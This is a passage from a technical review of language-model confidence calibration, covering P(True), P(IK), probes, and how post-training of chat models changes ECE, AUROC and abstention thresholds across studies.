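Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging multiple-choice options written by someone else, because every wrong answer is one the model itself assigned enough probability to generate. Samples from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, regardless of the judging model's size.

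Without examples from the task, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, but calibration was poor. Scores were typically close to 50%, and almost all of its arithmetic answers scored above 50%. The paper calls this setting "zero-shot", although the prompt included six example answers, already labelled true or false, about presidents, sums, missing words and the like. Three were true and three were false, and this even split may have pulled scores towards 50%, since nothing in the prompt indicated how often the model was right on the task being tested.

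With 20 graded examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC. But the team drew the examples at random from the test task, so this is weak evidence that self-evaluation transfers to new tasks. If a model solves 30% of a set of coding problems, about six of the 20 examples will be marked true, and the model can lower all its scores to match without getting any better at spotting which programs work. That would improve calibration and leave AUROC unchanged, much as the team observed. A test of transfer would need to put 20 graded trivia answers in the prompt and then ask about code.

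Listing five of the model's own sampled answers in the prompt before asking about one of them also helped. The gains were significant on trivia, arithmetic and Lambada, and smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval. The extra samples show whether the model's answers agree, which is the information that sampled-answer confidence uses. The benefit may have been smaller for code because two correct programs rarely look alike. Unlike graded examples, extra samples don't require known answers, so this method can be used on a task that nobody has graded.

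### Predicting success before answering

P(IK) is a better test of transfer because Kadavath and colleagues trained it on one task and measured it on others. They added an output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question they drew 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Log loss on those 30 examples is lowest when the model predicts a probability of two thirds.

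The two readouts have different ideal values. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, study the difference in general terms. If a model's sampled answers to a question are right with probability $\mu$, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then a confidence of $s$ has an expected Brier score of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - z)^2\big] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

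The last term comes from the randomness of sampling, and no prediction made before the answer is sampled can remove it. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the ideal P(IK) is 0.6, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for each right sample and 0 for each wrong one.

The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on TriviaQA alone or on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions together.

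| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For these scores, a question counted as known if the model got more than half of its samples right. If it got 60% right, a P(IK) of 0.6 would be perfect but would still add (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the Brier score before averaging, so not all of the score is error in P(IK).

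On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia ranked questions even better than it did on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864. Its Brier score was nevertheless worse. To see how this can happen, imagine a predictor that gives 0.4 to every question the model can answer and 0.1 to every question it can't, with equal numbers of each. It ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 = 0.185.$$

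The trivia-trained predictor was also mostly underconfident on new tasks. Adding arithmetic to the training data cut its Brier score on arithmetic from 0.194 to 0.042, while AUROC had much less room to improve.

Neither ranking nor calibration transferred well to Lambada. The predictor gave low scores to nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Training on all four tasks fixed most of this, but Lambada was then one of the training tasks. On GSM8K, the only task that was out-of-domain in both runs, more varied training raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 and improved calibration, but it also turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Someone using P(IK) on a new task could therefore not have known in advance whether to raise or lower its scores.

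P(IK) changed appropriately when the prompt included new information, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added context. For an obscure question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when they put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They computed one average of the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and another for questions it got wrong. The probe scored each new question by the position of its activations along the line between the two averages.

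| Test task | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

As in 2022, a predictor trained on trivia worked on simple arithmetic but did poorly on GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions did not help. A probe trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the activations contained useful information about those problems, but the probe trained on trivia did not pick it up. The probe's score isn't a probability, so the experiment can't show whether calibration transferred.

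### Base and chat models on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) in the base and chat versions of six models on MMLU. They asked each model whether each of the four options was correct, not only the one it would have chosen. The table shows ECE. In the two right-hand columns, the chat model received the question inside its chat template, with the proposed answer in the assistant's turn in one column and in the user's turn in the other.

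| Model | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, assistant's turn | Chat, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
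| Average | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

With the answer in the assistant's turn, all six chat models were worse calibrated than their base versions. The size of the gap depended mostly on the model family, with ECE rising by 4 to 9 points in the Llama and Qwen3 models and by 28 and 63 points in the two Gemma models. The Qwen3 chat models were not well calibrated despite the smaller rise, because their base versions already had errors of 0.133 and 0.164. As in the same team's test of option probabilities, the change also appears with a plain prompt, so the template isn't the main cause.

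Only one option in four is right, so a calibrated model should give an average P(True) of 0.25. If Gemma 3 4B was overconfident at every level, its ECE of 0.655 implies an average of about 0.90. It was accepting nearly every option, including options that contradicted each other. All three methods the team tried for eliciting confidence had this problem to some extent. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, total confidence across the four options, averaged over models, was between 198% and 315%.

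Here the model judges answer options it is given, whereas in the original use of P(True) it judges an answer it has just produced. Three of the four options are wrong, and a good model would rarely have given them. A bias toward answering "True" therefore causes more error here than in a test on the model's own answers, most of which may be right.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had chat models write full responses to MMLU questions, then asked each model whether its own responses were correct. For Llama 3 70B, ECE was 0.20 and AUROC only 0.58. The model was right on a little under 80% of the questions, so this is about what we would expect if it answered "yes" with near certainty almost every time. Qwen3 32B did much better, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.86. The study did not include base models, so the difference between the two could come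 from pretraining, post-training or both.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

When someone asks a chat model whether its answer is right, that answer is normally in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer into the user's message, as if the user had proposed it. On MMLU, average P(True) fell by 16 points and ECE by 10. They call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest presenting a model's answers as the user's whenever confidence matters.

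The fix worked best for Llama 3.1, whose chat versions ended up slightly better calibrated than the base versions. It brought Qwen3 30B most of the way back to its base version's calibration. Both Gemma models improved a lot but were still far worse calibrated than their base versions. In Qwen3 4B, confidence fell by 16 points while ECE barely changed, so the drop must have replaced one kind of error with another. The model probably became less confident in right options as well as wrong ones.

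The effect also appeared on three other tests and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows how much higher P(True) and its calibration error were when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Every row except the last is an average over the six open-weight models.

| Test | Difference in P(True) | Difference in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| GSM8K | 0.195 | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.071 |
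| MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.077 |

These results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to multiple choice. However, the team reports only the differences for GSM8K, TruthfulQA and open-ended MMLU, and gives no results for base models. These differences show that the position of the answer matters on these tasks, but they don't show that post-training made calibration worse.

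"Ownership" may also be the wrong explanation. In the MMLU test, the researchers wrote each of the four answer letters into the assistant's turn, so the models hadn't chosen them. The models may instead have learned that text in that position is usually right, since developers train them mostly on good responses. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put a model's own answers and another model's answers in the assistant's turn, then compare the model's confidence in each. If it is equally confident in both, the position of the answers explains its confidence better than ownership does.

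### Training a predictor of correctness

Researchers can train a model on graded answers to estimate P(True) instead of prompting it for the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues did this with about 20,000 answers from 16 datasets, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions. They kept the original model for answering and trained a LoRA adapter to judge the answers. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as the full set.

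Training included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Without this penalty, ECE was 0.299 instead of 0.108, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 instead of 0.716). Training meant to teach the model confidence could therefore distort the scale of that confidence if the model drifted too far from the original.

The predictors transferred well to some new conditions. They performed about as well on the social science parts of MMLU as on other parts, even though the training data contained almost no social science questions. Predictors trained on open-ended questions worked on multiple choice, and those trained on multiple choice also worked on open-ended questions, though less well. On questions with no known answer, the trained predictors gave lower confidence than prompting did. A probe on the unchanged model did not transfer effectively from multiple choice to open-ended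 questions, so adjusting the model's internal features seems to matter for transfer between formats.

To test transfer between datasets more directly, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether eight chat models had answered MMLU questions correctly, then tested it on TriviaQA.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) without training | 0.155 | 0.839 |
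| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The MMLU predictor ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was more than four times as high. Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern on arithmetic. Recalibrating the scores on a small amount of TriviaQA data removed most of the difference in ECE, so the problem was mainly the scale of the scores.

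Some ranking ability may have been lost despite the equal AUROCs. The MMLU predictor learned from eight models' answers, while the TriviaQA predictor learned from only one model's. When predictors were trained and tested on the same dataset, using eight models' answers instead of one's raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average. An eight-model predictor trained on TriviaQA would probably have had a higher AUROC than either.

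Probes often transfer worse than this. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot made-up facts, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Scores below 0.5 are worse than chance, meaning the probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. The proposed remedy is to train on several datasets at once.

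Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for a verification probe trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on TriviaQA. Training on TriviaQA and testing on MNLI gave 0.59. Transfer also varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a small Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the majority outcome when transferred between datasets, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the majority guess on average.

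Some of these failures may occur because probes learn other features of the answers instead of their correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested labels balanced to prevent this on three chat models with under 3 billion parameters. On two of the models, probes trained with ordinary right-or-wrong labels did at least as well on the training datasets, but those trained with balanced labels did better in five of six out-of-domain tests. A probe's score on familiar data therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will transfer.

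Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that needed different skills, the probes were no better than simple measures based on the model's output probabilities.

Prompted P(True) needs no training data, so it can't overfit to a training task, but Orgad and colleagues found that its performance still varied widely across tasks. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, AUROC was 0.66 on TriviaQA, 0.48 on maths problems and 0.45 on sentences designed to test for gender bias. In contrast, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), which covers P(True) and related methods on five recent models, reports that a measure of ranking stayed stable as the subjects became more specialized and accuracy fell. However, that comparison uses the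 best method for each combination of model and dataset, which makes the results look steadier than any single method's would.

### Whether the predictor reads the model or the question

A correctness predictor could detect something about the model's own knowledge, or it could estimate how hard the question is and whether the answer looks right. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that just one of the two could answer, each model's P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher when that model was the one that could answer, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both models.

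Later results suggest that self-knowledge plays an even smaller role. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B could learn to predict Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama 2 7B could. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama 3 70B's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B's were correct 78.2% of the time.

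Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades, so the predictor could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as a probe, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Recognizing hard questions is likely to transfer poorly, because a new task has new kinds of hard question, but checking an answer against general knowledge should transfer better.

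If another model can predict a chat model's mistakes equally well, a trained predictor's success may only show that the question and answer contain enough clues. It doesn't show that the chat model's own confidence has survived post-training.

### Base and chat models on free-form tasks

Very few experiments compare base and chat models on free-form tasks outside the data used to fit the confidence method. The closest is a test by Kapoor and colleagues on 62 easy programming problems. Neither their training data nor the questions they used for temperature scaling included code.

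| Mistral 7B | Problems solved | ECE, prompted | ECE, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Chat | 21% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

With prompting alone, the base model was worse calibrated than the chat model. Its ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.98 in programs, nearly three quarters of which failed. Base models can therefore be extremely overconfident on an unfamiliar task when given no examples. After training on graded answers to other tasks, the base model was much better calibrated, while the chat model was slightly worse than before.

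That could mean chat models are harder to calibrate out of domain, but the test is far too small to show this. The base model solved 17 problems and the chat model 13, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.09, so neither difference in AUROC is statistically reliable. Base Llama 2 7B also became slightly worse calibrated after training, so the chat version of Mistral was not unusual.

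*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) also provides evidence that base models can evaluate free-form answers. It tested whether Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B could predict the scores that a stronger model would give their open-ended responses. The models largely had this ability before any training for it, and training on 160 examples improved calibration on three held-out benchmarks. The experiment did not include chat models for comparison, and the scores came from other language models instead of known answers.

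Orgad and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets with unrestricted answers. They measured only AUROC, so their results can't show whether post-training changed calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report calibration for chat models on GSM8K and open-ended MMLU, but not for the base versions. Running their six base models on the same questions would allow the comparison.

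## Whether post-training loses information or only distorts the scale

A predictor trained on trivia can rank arithmetic questions well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Post-training may distort a model's own confidence in a similar way. Rescaling can correct this only if the chat model is still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In most comparisons of the same model before and after post-training, the chat model keeps much of the base model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it often loses some.

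### Calibration and resolution

Suppose a base model and its chat version give the same answers to 100 questions, and 70 of the answers are right. The base model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 25 of those are right. The chat model gives the first 50 answers a confidence of 0.99 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.85. For comparison, the table includes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7.

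| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.738 |
| Chat | 0.99 or 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.235 | 0.738 |
| Constant | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.500 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is the same for the base and chat models. Changing the chat model's 0.99 back to 0.9 and its 0.85 back to 0.5 would restore the base model's calibration exactly. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but no such change could make it useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because it gives both the same confidence.

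The Brier score combines these two properties, and a standard formula separates them. Put answers with the same confidence $f_k$ into a group of size $n_k$, and let $\bar o_k$ be the share of that group that is right and $\bar o$ the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o).$$

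The last term is 0.21 for all three models, since they are equally accurate. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is 0.04 for the base and chat models, whose groups are right 90% and 50% of the time, and zero for the constant model. The calibration term is 0.065 for the chat model and zero for the others, so it accounts for the whole rise in Brier score from 0.170 for the base model to 0.235 for the chat model. The chat model has a worse Brier score than the constant model despite having more information, so a higher Brier score after post-training doesn't show that information was lost.

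The failure of temperature scaling does not show that post-training loses information. If we treat each confidence as the probability of being right rather than wrong, a temperature of about 2.1 turns 0.99 into 0.9, but no temperature turns 0.85 into 0.5. Correcting the chat model's scale therefore requires shifting it as well as stretching it.

### What chat models show on their own

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun). It used up to 6,000 questions from each dataset, with no solved examples in the prompt, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

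The models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Plaut and colleagues expect more capable models to keep improving on AUROC but not on calibration.

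The AUROC result is much more certain than the calibration result. With only 14 models, the correlation of −0.21 for calibration has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration may well improve with accuracy. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC. Mixtral 8x7B was right 69% of the time with an AUROC of 0.62, while Llama 3 8B was right 59% of the time with an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC also varied by task. Average accuracy was about the same on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, but average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and 0.68 on HellaSwag.

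Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information but doesn't erase it. Some information does remain in the ten most accurate models, whose AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 tests. But Plaut and colleagues tested no base models. For those they rely on Kadavath and colleagues, who measured how well calibrated the option probabilities were, not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If post-training had lowered a model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70, Plaut and colleagues would have measured only the 0.70. Their results therefore rule out a total loss of information but not a large partial loss.

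### Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the token probabilities of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. They found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and a measure they call AUC. (Their main finding, that chat models' stated confidence is often better calibrated than these probabilities, concerns a different readout.)

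It would be easy to read this AUC as AUROC, but it is the area under a different curve. Suppose a model answers only the share $c$ of questions on which it is most confident, and call its accuracy on those questions $A(c)$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc.$$

In the worked example, the AUC is 0.84 for both the base and chat models and 0.70 for the constant model. A model that ranks its answers at random has an AUC equal to its accuracy. AUC can therefore fall either because the model ranks its answers less well or because it gets more of them wrong. The comparison by Tian and colleagues doesn't show which happened.

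Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, report enough results to tell whether post-training loses information or only distorts the scale. They tested the same pair of models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, law, algebra and computer security. The table shows averages for option probabilities.

| Llama 2 70B | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | AUC minus accuracy | AUROC |
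|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.588 | 0.148 | 0.731 | 0.143 | 0.738 |
| Chat | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.705 | 0.151 | 0.723 |

AUC fell by less than accuracy did, so lower accuracy can explain the whole drop. AUROC fell by only 0.015, which could easily be chance, since each dataset had at most 250 questions. But ECE rose by half, so for this model, post-training mostly changed the scale of its confidence scores.

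AUROC changed more on some individual datasets than it did on average. It fell from 0.72 to about 0.60 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and rose from 0.73 to about 0.76 on CommonsenseQA. With 250 questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the drop on MedQA may be real, but one of 12 datasets might also show such a drop by chance.

### When different answers are right

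Comparing AUROC before and after post-training can be misleading because the two versions of the model get different questions right. Suppose post-training corrects 15 of the answers that the base model in the worked example got wrong at a confidence of 0.5, without changing any of its confidences. The model now gets 40 of the 50 questions at that confidence right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but AUROC falls from 0.738 to 0.598. The order of the questions by confidence is unchanged, but more of the questions at the bottom of that order now have right answers, which lowers AUROC.

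One way around this is to test how well each version's confidence predicts whether another model's answers are correct. GPT-4 didn't give users its token probabilities, so Shrivastava and colleagues took GPT-4's answer to each question and used Llama 2's confidence in its own answer to estimate how likely GPT-4's was to be correct. This worked better than GPT-4's stated confidence, raising AUC from 0.805 to 0.821. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B did about equally well as substitutes. This supports the view that RLHF left Llama's ranking of questions by difficulty largely intact, although a ranking that works for another model's answers may be of little use for predicting Llama's own mistakes.

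In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also held the answers fixed and found a clearer loss. They tested 12 pairs of base and chat models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The models judged true and false statements in eight languages about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions.

The team measured P(True) both as a raw probability and divided by the combined probability of the "true" and "false" options. They also used a method that never asks for a judgment. It puts the statement $y$ after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and then after the same phrase with "false", and compares how likely the model finds it in each case:

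$$c = \sigma\big(\log q(y \mid \text{true}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false})\big).$$

In practice, they divided the difference by the statement's length and averaged over five wordings of the phrase. The table shows AUROC.

| Readout | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), raw | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.542 |
| P(True), divided by total | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
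| Likelihood comparison | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |

All three readouts ranked the statements less well after post-training. Under the plain prompt, more than half of the drop in AUROC for raw P(True) disappears after dividing by the total, so much of that drop probably came from the answer format. The likelihood comparison doesn't use true-or-false questions, so its drop can't come from how a model answers them. The chat template lowered AUROC further, and for P(True) divided by the total, its effect was far larger than that of post-training.

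Calibration alone would have been misleading, because ECE for the likelihood comparison improved from 0.140 in the base models to 0.088 in the chat models inside their template, even as AUROC fell. The Brier score stayed at about 0.24, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give on equal numbers of true and false statements. The confidences were probably clustered near 0.5, which keeps ECE low on such a set without separating true statements from false ones.

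A model that had lost some facts would also rank the statements less well, so this experiment can't separate a loss of knowledge from a loss of the ability to judge what it knows. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training only changes the scale.

Other comparisons are mixed. Post-training left Llama 3 70B's ranking of people by income unchanged in the census study, and it generally improved discrimination in the multilingual tests by Terranova and colleagues. But in the rewording experiment by Cox and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a lower AUROC than the base version. The two 70-billion-parameter models lost little ranking ability, and the models that lost more had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may keep more of this ability, but the studies also used different tasks and readouts, so size may not be the reason.

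### Losing information from one readout

A chat model can lose information from one readout and keep it in another. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped them by how many word pairs they shared. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% with the chat version.

Every question of this kind gets a sampled-answer confidence of 1, so the AUROC of that confidence on them is exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on them. That is weak, but it suggests the model's probabilities contained some information about correctness that the ten samples didn't show.

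Part of the loss comes from the small number of samples. A model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 will repeat it ten times in a row on 90% of questions, and one that gives it 0.90 will do so on 35%. On those questions, the measured confidence is 1 for both models. A hundred samples would usually be enough to tell the two models apart. Liu's results also vary a lot between chat models. All ten answers fell into one group on 5.5% of questions for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

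Token probabilities, like sampling, can misrepresent a model's confidence, because they also reflect choices of wording. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, point out that this irrelevant variation can dominate measures like token-level entropy. Instruction tuning can make answers wordier, which changes their token probabilities even if the model is no less sure of the facts.

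*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) compares two versions of semantic entropy, one that weights sampled answers by their likelihood and one that only counts them. The version that only counts answers worked significantly better on instruction-tuned models.

Confidence can even rank answers backwards without losing information. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the GRPO model's confidence before it wrote a solution had an AUROC of 0.32. Reversing the scores would give 0.68, higher than the starting model's 0.59. But a user would need problems with known answers to find out that the scores were backwards. The size of the reversal also varied by test, with AUROCs from 0.18 on AMC 2023 to 0.46 on AIME 2024.

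### How temperature scaling can change the ranking

Correcting a single confidence score with an increasing function can't change how the answers rank by confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) demonstrates this with models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. After the researchers fitted a correction to half of the data, nearly every confidence method had a low ECE, and the methods differed mainly in AUROC.

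Temperature scaling of several options is different. It always keeps the model's chosen answer, but it can change which questions the model is most confident about. If $p_1$ is the highest option probability, the confidence after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j>1}(p_j/p_1)^{1/T}}.$$

With two options, this depends only on $p_1$, so the questions stay in the same order. With more, it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Here are two invented questions with four options each, scaled with $T = 2.5$:

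| Question | Option probabilities | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.940, 0.020, 0.020, 0.020 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The model was more confident about question B than question A before scaling, but scaling reverses that order. Flattening raises small probabilities the most in relative terms, and question B has three that are large enough to matter. Applying a temperature to multiple-choice probabilities can therefore raise or lower AUROC. If a paper reports AUROC only after temperature scaling, it may be measuring a slightly different ranking from the model's original one.

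### What abstention and other decisions need

Whether a distorted scale matters depends on how someone uses the confidence scores. A person with time to check 50 of the 100 answers in the worked example should check the 50 with the lowest confidence. Only the ranking affects that choice, and the 50 answers would be the same for the base and chat models.

A model that has to decide for itself when to decline also needs a threshold. Under the scoring that Wei and colleagues describe, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 2 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. The base model in the example answers the questions where its confidence is 0.9, declines those where it is 0.5, and scores 45 − 10 = 35. The chat model's confidence is above the threshold on every question, so it answers them all and scores 70 − 60 = 10.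 Raising its threshold to 0.9 brings its score to 35 as well.

Plaut and colleagues tested this repair on their chat models, choosing each model's threshold from 20 questions with known answers. With a penalty of 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2 to 27 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 8B's rose from −24 to 10. Falcon 7B's rose from −113 to −3, but this is no evidence of good ranking, because a model can reach zero by declining every question. Choosing the threshold from 20 questions worked almost as well as using half of the data, but using 10 worked much worse.

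A fitted threshold is enough only while the penalty for a mistake stays the same, because a higher penalty requires a higher threshold. Someone who asks both casual and high-stakes questions needs a different threshold for each, and finding the right threshold for every penalty amounts to calibrating the whole scale. The same applies to any decision that weighs the probability of an error against the harm it would do.

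When the stakes are high, people may also care only about the most confident answers, but AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy on the most confident 10%, 25% and 50% of answers. Similar figures would help to interpret the Tülu 3 results. The final model gave confident answers about four times as often as the base model and was wrong on a larger share of them, but we can't tell from this whether its most confident answers would be less reliable than the base model's if we compared the same number from each.

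A threshold that works in one domain can fail in another even if the model ranks answers equally well in both. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.9 for the chat model accepts 45 of the 70 right answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones, so 90% of accepted answers are right. Now suppose that the model is right on only 40% of questions in a new subject, but that the threshold still accepts the same proportions of right and wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are right becomes

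$$\frac{0.4 \times 45/70}{0.4 \times 45/70 + 0.6 \times 5/30} = 0.72.$$

AUROC is still 0.738, but accepted answers are now wrong 28% of the time instead of 10%.

The ranking may also get worse in the new domain. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AUROC was 15% to 22% lower on Natural Questions than on in-domain benchmarks. The open-weight models in that review were all instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether their base versions would have lost less. Changing the threshold can compensate for lower accuracy, but with a weaker ranking the model has to decline more questions to keep the same error rate, and it may not reach that rate.

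## Confidence stated in words or numbers across domains

People who want to know how sure a chat model is usually ask it. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models state is often better calibrated than the confidence implied by their sampled answers, which suggested a way around the damage post-training does to a model's probabilities. But later results show that many chat models state a similar, high number whatever the subject, so they seem well calibrated only on subjects where they are accurate.

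### Knowledge or imitation

There are good reasons to expect a stated number to measure confidence better than a token probability. A model that always gives its best answer can still assign that answer only a 70% chance of being right. A stated number can also refer to the claim instead of its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

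The model may instead be copying how people talk about confidence, but people and models are good at different tasks. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at multiplying three small numbers, so human levels of confidence would have been too low for the quiz and too high for the multiplication. Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly stated confidence values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do.

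In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used linear probes to study the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. One probe could partly predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another could predict the confidence it would state. The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

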